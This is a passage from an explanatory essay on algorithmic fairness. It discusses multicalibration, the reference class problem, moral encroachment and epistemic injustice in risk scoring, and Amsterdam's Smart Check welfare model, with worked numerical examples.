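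Hedden also replies that calibration protects individuals from unfairness "in virtue of" their group membership. Hu answers that a model combines many features and does not first classify someone as a woman and then treat her accordingly. A statistic about women therefore cannot show that a particular woman got a bad score because she is a woman. We sometimes have other evidence for such a claim. In the job-change example, we knew from how the bank chose the rule that group B had more errors because it was outnumbered.

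Hu also argues that anyone with a general method for finding the right reference class would not need calibration, because they could look up each person's probability directly. But institutions usually have only partial knowledge. A bank may have good evidence that self-employment matters without knowing everything else that does, and correcting its scores for the self-employed would improve them. Hu's argument shows that calibration by race cannot determine what one person's score means, but it gives no reason to calibrate by race alone.

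### Calibrating for many groups at once

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed multicalibration, which requires a model to be calibrated in every group of a large family, including groups that overlap. For every group S in the family and every score v, apart from very small slices of a group, it requires

| v − (share of people in S with score v who have the outcome) | ≤ α

where α is the error the developer will tolerate. The family might contain every group that a combination of four recorded attributes can define.

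The method starts with any model and searches for a group and a score that break this condition. It then moves those people's scores to the observed rate and searches again. In the opening example, it would change the scores of the self-employed from 0.6 to 0.4 and everyone else's to 0.65, which would reduce the average squared error from 0.24 to 0.23. Every correction reduces this error, which cannot go below zero, so the process has to end.

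The result is at least as accurate as the original model. It can also stop a lender from assigning everyone in a poor community the same low estimated chance of repaying, which ordinary calibration allows. If the family includes a group made up of the community's good borrowers, their scores must reflect their better record.

The guarantee covers only groups that are large enough and that the recorded features can identify. In the simplest bound that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give, which they later improve, going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles the amount of data needed, but halving the size of the smallest group multiplies that amount by 64. If nothing in the files distinguishes good borrowers from bad ones, multicalibration will not help the good borrowers. It also takes the labels as given, so a model that is multicalibrated on arrests may be wrong about how likely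 people are to commit crimes.

*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) tries to reduce the need for clean labels by measuring and correcting multicalibration with weak labels, which give only partial or indirect information about the outcome. In its toy experiments, the researchers know how the weak labels arise from the true ones, but an auditor of arrest records usually lacks this information.

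Companies have been slow to adopt multicalibration, partly because developers struggle to say which groups to protect. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version used at Meta that needs only a list of features, such as age and country, and searches for combinations where the scores are too high or too low. Someone still has to choose the features. Meta has used the method on hundreds of models, and in live tests it beat a standard calibration method on 24 of 27 models. These results show that multicalibration is practical and often improves predictions, but not that it made decisions fairer.

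### Fairness depends on the groups we choose

In *Fairness and Randomness in Machine Learning*, Derr and Williamson (2025) argue that mathematics can never settle this choice. They use the work of Richard von Mises, who based probability on long sequences of observations. For von Mises, a sequence of zeros and ones is random relative to a set of selection rules if picking out entries by any of those rules leaves the long-run frequency of ones unchanged. For example, if a coin lands heads half the time overall, it should also land heads half the time when we count only every third toss.

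Now let each entry be a prediction about one person, with a one for everyone the model flags, and let the selection rules pick out social groups. The sequence is random relative to those rules if

share flagged in each group = share flagged overall

Being random relative to a set of groups is mathematically the same property as being fair to them, and the fairness criterion depends on what the sequence contains. If it contains a model's decisions about everyone, the criterion is that the model flags the same share of every group. If it contains only the decisions about people with the same outcome, the criterion is equal error rates. If it contains the outcomes of people with the same score, the criterion is the weaker form of calibration, under which people with the same score have the same rate of the outcome in every group.

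No useful set of predictions can flag people at the same rate in every possible group. If a model flags 30 per cent of people, those people also form a group, and the rate in that group is 100 per cent. Only a model that gives everyone the same prediction would have equal rates in all groups, so Derr and Williamson conclude that "perfectly fair" data either do not exist or are useless for statistics.

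The equivalence follows from the definitions and, as they acknowledge, covers only fairness in this narrow statistical sense. It still shows that a claim of statistical fairness is incomplete until someone names the groups. Age, sex and race are usually named because of how societies have treated people, and we could not learn that from any property of the data.

### When two models disagree about a person

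Multicalibration also allows two models to give Ana different scores, even when both are calibrated for every group on the same list. This is a form of predictive multiplicity. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) shows how to use such disagreements to improve the models.

Suppose two models predict the risk of default for 1,000 people. For 200 of them, the first model's predictions average 60 per cent and the second's average 40 per cent. These 200 people form a new reference class, and at least one model must be wrong about its average. If 84 of them defaulted, the true rate is 42 per cent. The procedure lowers each of the first model's predictions for this group by 18 points, which reduces that model's average squared error over all 1,000 people by 0.2 × 0.18², or about 0.006. It then looks for another large group on which the models disagree.

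Two people who accept the same data therefore cannot end up with two models that are equally good and impossible to improve, yet make substantially different predictions for many people. Researchers often appear to find such pairs because they search within one fixed family of models, such as small decision trees, and a model that reconciles the two may fall outside that family.

In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran the procedure 4,517 times on five datasets, including COMPAS. It always finished within seven rounds, and disagreement nearly always fell to zero. But when they combined many models in sequence, the order affected the result. On one dataset, the final squared error was 0.155 with one order and 0.146 with another.

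They also prove that if one model is accurate for a minority, reconciling it with a worse one preserves most of that accuracy. The theorem applies only if the group's share of the population is at least √(4ε + 3α), where ε is the difference in predictions that counts as a disagreement and α is the share of people on whom the models may still disagree. With the values used in the experiments (ε = 0.2 and α = 0.05), that share is at least 97 per cent. Covering a group of 10 per cent would require values such as ε = 0.001 and α = 0.002. The procedure may do better in practice, but at the settings tested the theorem offers real minorities little protection.

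Agreement between forecasters also doesn't prove that their probability is the true one. Roth and colleagues imagine a world with a 50 per cent chance of rain every day, and another in which God has chosen the rainy days in advance by tossing a coin. The records would look the same, so two forecasters could agree on 50 per cent in either world.

The models will still disagree about some people. Roth and colleagues discuss a man called Kasey, who is in the last 1 per cent and gains nothing from the models' agreement about everyone else. They suggest giving such cases to a panel of experts, or using whichever prediction favours the person. Either is practical because there are few such cases. This seems a sensible way to decide how to treat Kasey, though it doesn't establish what his probability is.

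### Whether deep networks ease the problem

Buchholz argues that deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of simple units, can sometimes overcome the reference class problem. In older statistical methods, using many features defines a narrow class but makes the model likely to memorise its training data. But some very large networks fit their training data perfectly and still predict new cases well. One explanation is that the usual training method favours simple solutions and gives irrelevant features little weight. Such a network would use a narrow class defined by nearly all the relevant features and few irrelevant ones.

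Buchholz limits the claim to prediction from data with very many features, and accepts that it fails if training stops at a poor solution or if small changes to the input mislead the network. His main example is image classification, where the pixels nearly always determine the right label. A good network therefore comes close to being a perfect predictor, and for a perfect predictor the problem disappears anyway. Whether someone will repay a loan, however, depends partly on events that have not happened yet, so a network cannot find the right class for Ana from her features alone. A network can also be accurate on average and still fail a small group, as the one that relied on the backgrounds of bird photographs did.

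### The complaint of not being treated as an individual

Suppose the bank has done everything it reasonably can, and 60 per cent is the best available estimate of Ana's risk. She might still object that the bank has judged her by what other people did.

A well-known example suggests that good statistics can be the wrong kind of evidence. In the philosopher Renée Bolinger's version, 1,000 people attend a rodeo and only 10 paid. The chance that a randomly chosen spectator sneaked in is 99 per cent, yet most people would not want a court to make him pay damages on that evidence alone. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) explain this by pointing out that the statistic would be the same even if he had paid, whereas a witness who saw him climb the fence would probably have said something different if he had bought a ticket.

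The same contrast applies to a loan file. Whether Ana paid her bills affects her payment record but has almost no effect on the default rate in her postcode. Yet her record is evidence of what she will do only because people with similar records have tended to behave in a certain way. As Frederick Schauer argues in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), even evidence that seems to concern one individual relies on generalisations. If Ana had a right to be judged without them, the bank would have no way to assess her application.

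Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen (2011) suggests that treating people as individuals means using all the relevant information we can reasonably get about them, including statistics. On this view, Ana has a complaint if the bank ignored her self-employment, but not if it took account of everything available. Benjamin Eidelson, in *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), asks more specifically that we give reasonable weight to evidence of how a person has used their freedom to shape their life, and that we not belittle their ability to choose. A bank that relies on Ana's postcode and ignores her ten years of paid bills fails this test, even if considering the bills would hardly improve its average accuracy.

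Eidelson's account explains why a payment record seems a fairer basis for refusal than a postcode. But the account is harder to apply than it looks, because a missed payment may reflect a lost job rather than a choice. Hu mentions the value of individuality but is more concerned that judging fairness by the "average" woman may reflect the position of better-off women and overlook the most marginalised.

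### Whether a belief can wrong someone

The historian John Hope Franklin was at his club in Washington when a white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were Black and few of its members were, so the statistics may have supported her guess that he was an attendant. Many people think she wronged Franklin by believing this, and not only by giving him an order.

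In *Doxastic Wronging* (2019), Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder argue that beliefs can wrong people. They describe someone with a drinking problem who stays sober at a party but gets wine on their sleeve when another guest spills it. The spouse smells the wine and concludes that their partner has been drinking. The evidence is fairly good, but the belief hurts and seems to call for an apology.

This creates a puzzle if the evidence made the belief reasonable, because we would then owe people apologies for reasoning well. Moral encroachment, one proposed solution, is the view that the moral stakes help determine how much evidence a belief needs, so a belief that would wrong someone needs more evidence than a harmless one. If wrongly believing that a partner has relapsed is nine times as bad as failing to believe it when it is true, the formula that gave the bank its threshold would require a probability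 above 0.9 to justify the belief.

Sarah Moss, in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), applies a similar idea to beliefs about probabilities, which makes her argument more relevant to risk scores. She argues that when we judge someone by statistics about a group, we often have a moral duty to keep in mind that they may be an exception. Someone with this duty may not even know that Franklin is *probably* an attendant. Bolinger adds that many people rely on the same racial generalisations, so their mistakes repeatedly affect the same individuals. A Black member of the club might have to correct such a guess every week, while a white member might never have to.

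Georgi Gardiner (2018) objects that we can usually explain what is wrong with such beliefs without bringing in morality. The club's attendants all wore uniforms and Franklin did not, so the woman ignored better evidence and used the wrong reference class. This explanation is convincing for the club but less helpful for the spilled wine, where the spouse may not have overlooked any evidence.

Another objection is that morality gives us the wrong kind of reason for belief. If someone offered to make a large donation to charity if you believed the earth was flat, the donation would not make that belief reasonable. James Fritz (2020) argues that a moderate form of moral encroachment can answer this objection, because the harm of acting on a false belief bears on whether the evidence is good enough to rely on. He thinks Basu's more radical form, in which the belief itself is the wrong, has no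 good answer.

Extending the view from beliefs to probabilities causes a further difficulty. If the bank lowered the estimated risk for each of the 100 borrowers from 60 to 40 per cent because a false suspicion would wrong them, it would expect 40 defaults and get 60. Moss's view does not require this, since we can doubt whether we know a probability without replacing it with a lower one. A bank that wants to protect applicants from wrongful suspicion can instead raise its threshold for refusal, which is in line with Douglas's view of where values belong.

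Moral encroachment matters more for what people do with a score. A loan officer who sees a score of 0.6 and concludes that Ana will default would be wrong about 40 in every 100 people with that score. The officer could refuse the loan without drawing that conclusion.

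## When people are wronged as sources of knowledge

Ana knows things that the bank does not, such as why she became self-employed and how much work she has booked for next year. If the loan officer ignores what she says because her score is high, the bank may misjudge her risk. Some philosophers think the bank may also wrong her by failing to treat her as someone with knowledge to offer.

Miranda Fricker coined the term "epistemic injustice" for this kind of wrong, which Black feminist writers had discussed earlier. Testimonial injustice, one of the two forms she distinguishes, occurs when prejudice leads a hearer to give someone's word less credit than it deserves. *Testimonial Injustice* (Fricker, 2007) takes an example from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood rightly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé, but her fiancé's father dismisses this as "female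 intuition". He may mean well, but he misses the truth and fails to treat her as someone who could know it. Fricker accepts some use of stereotypes, because hearers need quick ways to judge whom to believe and some stereotypes are reliable.

Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people cannot make sense of an important part of their lives because unequal power has left society without the concepts they need. Fricker's example is Carmita Wood, who was sexually harassed before there was a term for it. *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* (Milano and Prunkl, 2025) recounts how Wood met Lin Farley of Cornell University, whose students had described similar experiences in a seminar. By comparing their experiences, the women recognised a pattern and named it.

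### A score believed over the person

NarxCare software scores American patients on their risk of misusing opioid painkillers. *Dosing Discrimination* describes it as the dominant platform of its kind. *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning* (Pozzi, 2023) discusses Kathryn, whom a hospital discharged in July 2020 while she was still unwell. Her doctor mentioned her high risk scores, and pharmacies also turned her away. Kathryn knew that she had never misused drugs, but her testimony counted for less than the score.

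Pozzi argues that doctors treat such scores as "markers of trustworthiness", much as people in seventeenth-century England treated being a gentleman. Doctors hardly need such markers when an X-ray shows a broken bone, but with chronic pain the patient's word may be the main evidence. NarxCare's maker says its scores should aid medical decisions, not replace them, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. But in a study that Pozzi cites, clinicians reported refusing prescriptions to new patients with worrying monitoring records, except for acute conditions they could verify.

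How much weight a patient's word deserves depends on what the patient says. Suppose a score correctly puts a patient's risk of opioid misuse at 30 per cent. If 80 per cent of people who misuse opioids deny it, as do 99 per cent of those who don't, a denial lowers the risk only to 26 per cent. But suppose the patient explains that a surgeon prescribed the drugs after an operation, and the hospital confirms it. If such an explanation can be confirmed for 60 per cent of people who don't misuse opioids and 10 per cent of those who do, the risk falls to 7 per cent, provided that the score did not already take the operation into account. A doctor may therefore be right to give little weight to the denial, but would be reasoning badly by refusing to listen to the explanation.

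### Wronged without losing anything

Symons and Alvarado (2022), in *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies*, argue that being wronged as a knower is different from losing a benefit. In the television series *Everybody Hates Chris*, a teacher gives a Black pupil extra help because she wrongly assumes that he is less capable and comes from a broken home. She also applies on his behalf for a scholarship for children of single parents who rent. When Chris says that he has two parents and they own their house, she replies, "Sure you do." The teacher wrongs Chris as a knower even though she gives him more help than his classmates.

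Using forecasts of failure to offer students support, as suggested earlier, is better than using them to reject students. But an adviser who trusts the forecast over a student's own account of how the course is going could repeat the teacher's mistake.

Symons and Alvarado also discuss Glenn Rodriguez, a New York prisoner with an exemplary record of rehabilitation. A parole board refused to release him, citing his COMPAS score. The developer kept the weights secret, so Rodriguez compared his score and questionnaire with those of other prisoners and found one answer that seemed to account for his result. His supervisor agreed and wrote to the prison system asking for a new assessment, but the score did not change. Symons and Alvarado see a hermeneutical injustice to Rodriguez, who could not understand what had happened to him, and a harm to the supervisor, whose word counted for less than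 the score.

The first of these classifications seems doubtful. Rodriguez could explain quite clearly that one answer might have had too much weight, so he had the concepts he needed. He lacked information that a company was keeping secret. His complaint is serious, but it differs from Carmita Wood's, and disclosing the weights would have largely answered it.

### Categories fixed by other people

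Researchers often distinguish allocative harms, in which a system withholds a loan or a job, from representational harms, in which it demeans or stereotypes a group. Edenberg and Wood (2023), in *An Epistemic Lens on Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that epistemic injustice is the root of many representational harms. On their account, prejudice shapes the assumptions people use to interpret the world, and software learns and reinforces these assumptions.

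Edenberg and Wood give the example of software that assigns people a gender. *Gender Shades* measured how often such products chose the wrong label. Edenberg and Wood question the assumptions behind the task, including that there are only two categories, that a face reveals which one applies, and that others can decide this without the person's participation. More accurate software would still rely on these assumptions. Milano and Prunkl make a similar complaint about social media companies, whose moderation systems apply rigid categories that users have little power to change.

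Another example is translation software. When researchers translated "she is a doctor" and "he is a nurse" into a language without gendered pronouns and back again, the doctor became "he" and the nurse "she". Google later changed its product to show the ambiguity and ask the user to choose. This respects what the user knows and is more accurate, because the sentence in the other language did not specify the gender that the software had been adding.

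The claim about roots is harder to establish. Edenberg and Wood point out that Facebook's delivery of job advertisements remained skewed even when advertisers chose neutral criteria. In one study, advertisements for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85 per cent women. They say we would expect the skew to persist if its cause lay in deep-seated beliefs. We would also expect this if the delivery system used proxies to predict who would click, so the persistence does not show which explanation is right.

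Some representational harms also don't seem to wrong anyone as a knower. In 2015, Google Photos labelled a user's Black friends as gorillas. The label was degrading whether or not it affected anyone's credibility. Edenberg and Wood could reply that such depictions help to sustain beliefs about whose word should be believed. But then the depiction would be a cause of epistemic injustice as well as a possible result of it.

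### Treatment that people cannot compare

Wood learned by talking to other women that they shared her experience. Milano and Prunkl argue that online profiling makes this harder because each person sees different content and cannot see what others are shown. They call this epistemic fragmentation. In a 2015 experiment, setting a user's gender to female in Google's advertising settings led to fewer advertisements for highly paid jobs. A woman who sees advertisements only for badly paid jobs cannot tell whether everyone else sees the same ones.

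They describe three ways in which isolation can prevent understanding. People may never form a concept for what is happening to them, especially if a machine has sorted them into a category that matches no familiar social group. They may have a concept that the people in charge do not adopt. Or they may know what discrimination is without realising that it has happened to them. Researchers, not the patients, discovered the disparity in the hospital that used cost as a measure of illness.

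In the advertising case, the concept of sex discrimination already exists, but the woman doesn't know which ads other people are shown. We could doubt whether this is hermeneutical injustice. The difference between a missing fact and a missing concept matters in practice, because an outside audit can supply the fact, whereas people may need to talk to one another at length to develop the concept. The internet can help them do this, and Milano and Prunkl acknowledge that it has never been easier for members of marginalised groups to find each other.

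### Measuring epistemic unfairness

Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, propose a way to measure such harms. They define an epistemic deficit as the gap between an ideal condition I* and the actual condition I:

deficit = | I* − I |

For testimonial injustice, I* is how reliable a speaker is and I is how much credibility the speaker gets. For hermeneutical injustice, I* is the stock of shared concepts and I is the part of that stock a person can use.

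They then borrow indices that economists use for income. One is the Gini index, where ν is the amount of some good that each of N people has, such as credibility or attention:

G = (sum of |νᵢ − νⱼ| over all i and j) / (2N² × average ν)

The Gini index, a measure of inequality, is zero when everyone is given the same credibility. Suppose four patients are each right 90 per cent of the time, but doctors give two of them a credibility of 0.9 and the other two only 0.6. The average credibility deficit is 0.15 and the Gini index is 0.10. If the doctors gave all four 0.6, the average deficit would double to 0.30, but the Gini index would fall to zero. An inequality index can therefore fail to reflect an injustice that affects everyone it covers, so an auditor would need to report the deficits as well.

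Quaresmini and colleagues tested several indices on a simulated social network of 100 people in two equal groups with different opinions. They compared a platform that left everyone's influence unchanged with one that repeatedly boosted a single group and one that boosted a random half of users. Both boosts made attention more unequal on most indices, and the random boost had the larger effect. But only the targeted boost substantially increased the separation between the groups, and an index of overall inequality would not show that increase.

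The results for opinions are harder to interpret. The ratio between the top and bottom fifths ended at 2.67 with the targeted boost, 2.33 with no boost and 2.29 with the random one. Yet the separation between the groups' opinions fell under the targeted boost, because amplifying one group drew both towards similar views. That is not obviously an improvement if they agree because the platform amplified one side. The simulation also does not compare the attention and opinions it measures with what anyone deserved, so it tests the indices but not the definition of a deficit. Quaresmini and colleagues accept that their measures depend on finding good stand-ins for goods such as credibility, which is the same problem as choosing a label.

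### Can a model be prejudiced?

The complaint is that a doctor or a parole board gave a person's word too little credit, and they can do that by trusting a risk score too much. This is true even though a risk score is more like a thermometer reading than testimony, since producing a score is not vouching for it.

Prejudice is a more serious difficulty. Hummel (2026), in *Privilege Under Review*, notes that Fricker understands it as a judgement that resists counterevidence because of emotional investment. A model has no such investment, and a doctor who defers to its score may simply trust computers too much. Hummel argues that this documented tendency, known as automation bias, is epistemic injustice only if prejudice causes it. Discounting someone's word can also be justified if the model is more accurate.

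Pozzi had already argued in 2023 that the injustice is structural. When an institution expects doctors to follow a score that patients cannot challenge, it excludes patients' testimony without any doctor deciding to do so. Fricker allows that social power can operate without anyone in particular exercising it, but her definition of testimonial injustice refers to a hearer's prejudice, so Pozzi's argument extends the concept.

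The extension is most convincing when the distortion affects some groups more than others. Pozzi notes that opioid scores may use criminal history, which counts against patients from heavily policed groups. Even an unprejudiced doctor who relies on the score would believe those patients less often. Language models come closer to Fricker's original cases because they respond to people's own words. Fricker mentions that a speaker's accent can affect how much credibility a hearer gives them, and the experiments on African American English found that models judged writers less intelligent because of their dialect. Arguably, the institution that relies on the model commits the injustice, even though the distortion comes from the model.

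Hummel accepts that NarxCare involves epistemic injustice. One study compared a component of the software with a standard screening test, and the patients the component wrongly flagged were more likely to report disability, poor health and severe pain. The software therefore seems to fail some of the people who most need painkillers. This shows that the score gets more credibility than it deserves and patients get less than they deserve, but not that prejudice was the cause. Hummel therefore applies a weaker criterion to NarxCare than the one he sets for others.

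He also warns that demanding evidence can itself be unfair. People with fibromyalgia have pain that established tests do not detect, so accepting only test results as evidence would exclude what they know.

### What the idea adds

Much of what happened to Kathryn can be described more simply as a wrong score that nobody checked. Error rates measure how often scores are wrong, and due process, the right to a fair hearing, covers the failure to check. The concept of epistemic injustice would be unnecessary if it only renamed these two problems.

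The idea does add something about how much weight a hearing gives to what people say. Rodriguez's supervisor put the case in writing, but the letter changed nothing. A procedure can let everyone speak and still discount some people's words because of who they are. The idea also explains why a right of appeal may be of little use to people who cannot tell that they have anything to appeal, as with the job advertisements. And it identifies a wrong in cases like Chris's, where the person gains from the decision and has no reason to contest it.

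None of this makes epistemic injustice decisive. Hummel argues that other considerations, such as a patient's safety, could sometimes outweigh it.

### Letting people help set the categories

Hummel separates the question of how to define a problem from the question of which tool best solves it. The distinction suggests that affected people have most to contribute to the first question, for example whether a clinic should aim to prescribe fewer opioids or to relieve pain safely. *Automated opioid risk scores*, an earlier paper by Pozzi, warns of "automated hermeneutical appropriation", in which a system's way of understanding a problem displaces that of the people involved. Hummel mentions an argument that airline passengers should have no say in how to fly the plane, however much they care about landing safely. But passengers do know where they need to go. Similarly, patients who cannot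 judge a model's design may still know that it measures the wrong thing.

This could mean asking people to state their own gender, giving users a say in moderation categories, or including patients' accounts in the labels. It could also mean giving people ways to compare how a system treats them. Edenberg and Wood suggest that platforms show advertisers how delivery is likely to be skewed and help them design advertisements that appeal to a wider audience.

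There is some evidence that such contributions make a difference. Rodriguez and his fellow prisoners identified a possible fault in a secret model by pooling what they knew. The term "sexual harassment" began with women comparing their experiences, and in 1986 the US Supreme Court recognised harassment as a form of employment discrimination. In the study of depression records, many patients who reported severe symptoms had no recorded diagnosis, so including patients' reports can change which patients a model classifies as ill. These cases show that affected people can notice what institutions miss, but not how often formal consultation leads to a better model.

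Participation can also be a burden. Quaresmini and colleagues include "epistemic exploitation" in their list of injustices: marginalised people do an unfair share of the work of explaining their situation to others, often without pay. A hospital that asks patients to help define its categories should therefore pay them for their time and be willing to change the categories in response to what they say.

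## What better data and models can and cannot repair

If a model treats people unfairly because it uses bad evidence, better evidence or a better rule should make it fairer. Developers have attempted many such repairs, but outsiders can rarely see the results. One exception is Smart Check, a model that Amsterdam built to screen welfare applications. The city gave journalists the code and documents, and ran the journalists' tests on its own data.

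### Before, during and after training

A developer can change the data before training, the objective during training, or the predictions afterwards. Group-robust training changes the objective. So does adding a penalty for inequality, in which case the algorithm minimises

average error + λ × (gap between groups)

where a larger λ means giving up more accuracy to narrow the gap. Setting a separate threshold for each group changes the predictions.

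Reweighting changes the data by giving some past cases more influence than others. In a method that the computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders developed, each case from group g with label y gets the weight

w = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

This is the share of such cases we would expect if group and label were unrelated, divided by their actual share. Suppose a city has records of 1,000 investigations, 600 of people with Western nationalities and 400 of people with non-Western ones. Investigators found a problem in 240 cases in each group.

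| | Cases | Expected if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, problem found | 240 | 288 | 1.20 |
| Western, no problem | 360 | 312 | 0.87 |
| Non-Western, problem found | 240 | 192 | 0.80 |
| Non-Western, no problem | 160 | 208 | 1.30 |

In the raw records, 40 per cent of Western cases and 60 per cent of non-Western ones have problems. With the weights, the figure is 48 per cent in each group, so features that merely indicate nationality are less useful to the algorithm for predicting problems.

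If investigators had been too quick to find fault with non-Western applicants, the weights would offset this on average, though they could not identify the mislabelled cases. If the difference was real, the same weights would introduce error into correct records. The calculation does not show which is true. Reweighting also does not guarantee equal error rates, because the remaining features may still predict better for one group.

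### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Over six years, the Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud after using an algorithm to create risk profiles. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), from a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, describes how Amsterdam tried to do better.

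The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation, a job caseworkers had been doing. Investigators could demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes, yet they found nothing wrong in more than half of the applications they investigated. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share that uncovered a problem, and no bias against vulnerable groups.

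The city chose a type of model whose predictions are easy to explain. The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register lists assessments of the model's effects on privacy and human rights. It also describes human checks. One employee would review each flag, another would investigate if the flag seemed justified, and a third would decide on the application. The city trained staff not to trust the model too much.

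The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection bodies approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, did not. The council's comments led the city to use fewer features and drop age, and the city called its input "valuable" on Open Research Amsterdam. In March 2022 the council still asked the city to stop, arguing that the model was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

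The training data had weaknesses that consultation could not remove. The data came from about 3,400 past investigations, so they mostly described people already chosen for investigation. The city admitted that the labels depended partly on subjective judgement, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. More than half of the training cases had the label "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged about 7 per cent of people.

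### Which errors the city measured

Amsterdam decided to equalise the false positive share, which is the number of people in a group whom the model wrongly flags, divided by the total number of people in that group. The false positive rate divides the same number by only those group members who should not be flagged. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
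|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest that the model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants, but a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. Fairness criteria can conflict in this way when base rates differ, and the figures imply that about 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants in the data deserved investigation.

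The city chose its measure to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly, but the measure does not capture all of that burden. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7 per cent of both groups, non-Dutch applicants whose applications were in order would still have had a 34 per cent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 per cent for Dutch ones. This is because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants had applications that were in order, so the same percentage of wrongful flags would have put each of them at greater risk.

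### What happened when the city corrected the bias

The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which institutions rarely do before introducing a model. After finding that the model was biased against people with non-Western nationalities, the city reweighted the training data, following the pattern in the example above.

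| | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch, by 30%; non-Western, almost twice as often | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model | Almost no difference | Men |
| Reweighted model in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Reweighting nearly equalised the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants. But the share of flags that were wrong became more unequal between the two groups. The false positive rates of full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked, also became more unequal. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that fixing bias against migrants in general might leave bias against migrant women, or against migrant women in particular neighbourhoods.

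The city then tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July according to the city's register. The model led to more investigations and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. It also wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often, the reverse of the original bias.

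The excess of flags is easier to explain. Suppose half of the training cases deserve investigation but only 7 per cent of new applicants do, and nothing else differs. An applicant who scores 0.56, the city's threshold, would then have only about a 9 per cent chance of deserving investigation. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have solved this problem.

Nobody has established why the bias reversed. The applicants may have changed, or the correction may have suited the old applications better than the new ones. Chance could also have contributed. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 9 per cent of the men and 11 per cent of the women, the error rate for women would have been 22 per cent higher. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large almost one time in five. The pilot therefore gives good reason to doubt that the correction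 worked, but weaker evidence that the model had acquired a lasting bias against women.

Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, told the council in late November 2023, "I have decided to stop the pilot." The team had wanted another 12 months to improve the model. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The decision seems reasonable, since the model might be biased and was no more effective to make up for it. But Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, points out that the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own tests had found to be biased. When the Pulitzer Center published its article, the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process.

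### Whether fairness costs accuracy

Many researchers argue that making a model fairer makes it less accurate. They reason that if an algorithm picks the most accurate rule from a set, excluding some rules as unfair can never lead to a more accurate choice and may lead to a less accurate one. In criminal justice, the lost accuracy would mean extra crimes by people whom a fairer model recommended for release.

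A less discriminatory model is sometimes equally accurate. When it seems less accurate, the loss may be an illusion caused by wrong labels. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, of whom 500 have a previous conviction. In both groups, 300 of those 500 reoffend and nobody else does. Police arrest all 300 reoffenders in B but only 150 in A. Here are three rules a model might use. The last two flag equal shares of both groups.

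| Who the model flags | Accuracy on arrests | Accuracy on offences |
|---|---|---|
| People with convictions in B | 82.5% | 75% |
| Nobody | 77.5% | 70% |
| People with convictions in A and B | 72.5% | 80% |

An algorithm that learns from arrests will choose the first rule. Flagging people in both groups who have convictions appears ten points less accurate than that rule when measured against arrests, but it is five points better at predicting offences.

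The example also shows why a fairness requirement does not reliably fix bad labels. An algorithm that must flag equal shares of both groups, but still learns from arrests, would flag nobody, which is the worst of these rules at predicting offences. And if police had caught every offender, the arrests would be correct and the apparent loss of accuracy from flagging both groups would be real.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, use ProPublica's COMPAS data to dispute the supposed cost of fairness. They compared Black defendants with similar defendants of other races, using weighting, matching and a machine-learning method for estimating causal effects. Black defendants' risk scores were 12 to 19 per cent higher, depending on the method.

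They then trained a standard model on the data, counting COMPAS scores of 6 or more as high risk. Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as others to be high risk in the data, and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions. One reason a model can exaggerate a difference in this way is that it predicts whichever label is more probable. If 60 per cent of people with certain features are high risk, it will label all of them high risk.

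Next, they adjusted the model until it rated nearly equal shares of both groups as high risk. Accuracy fell by 31 per cent for Black defendants and by 4.5 per cent for everyone else. They also compared the predictions with later arrests. The paper reverses the meaning of "false positive" partway through, but its discussion implies the following changes.

| Error, judged by later arrests | Before | After |
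|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rated high risk | 90 | 3 |
| Wrongly rated low risk | 231 | 421 |
| Total | 321 | 424 |

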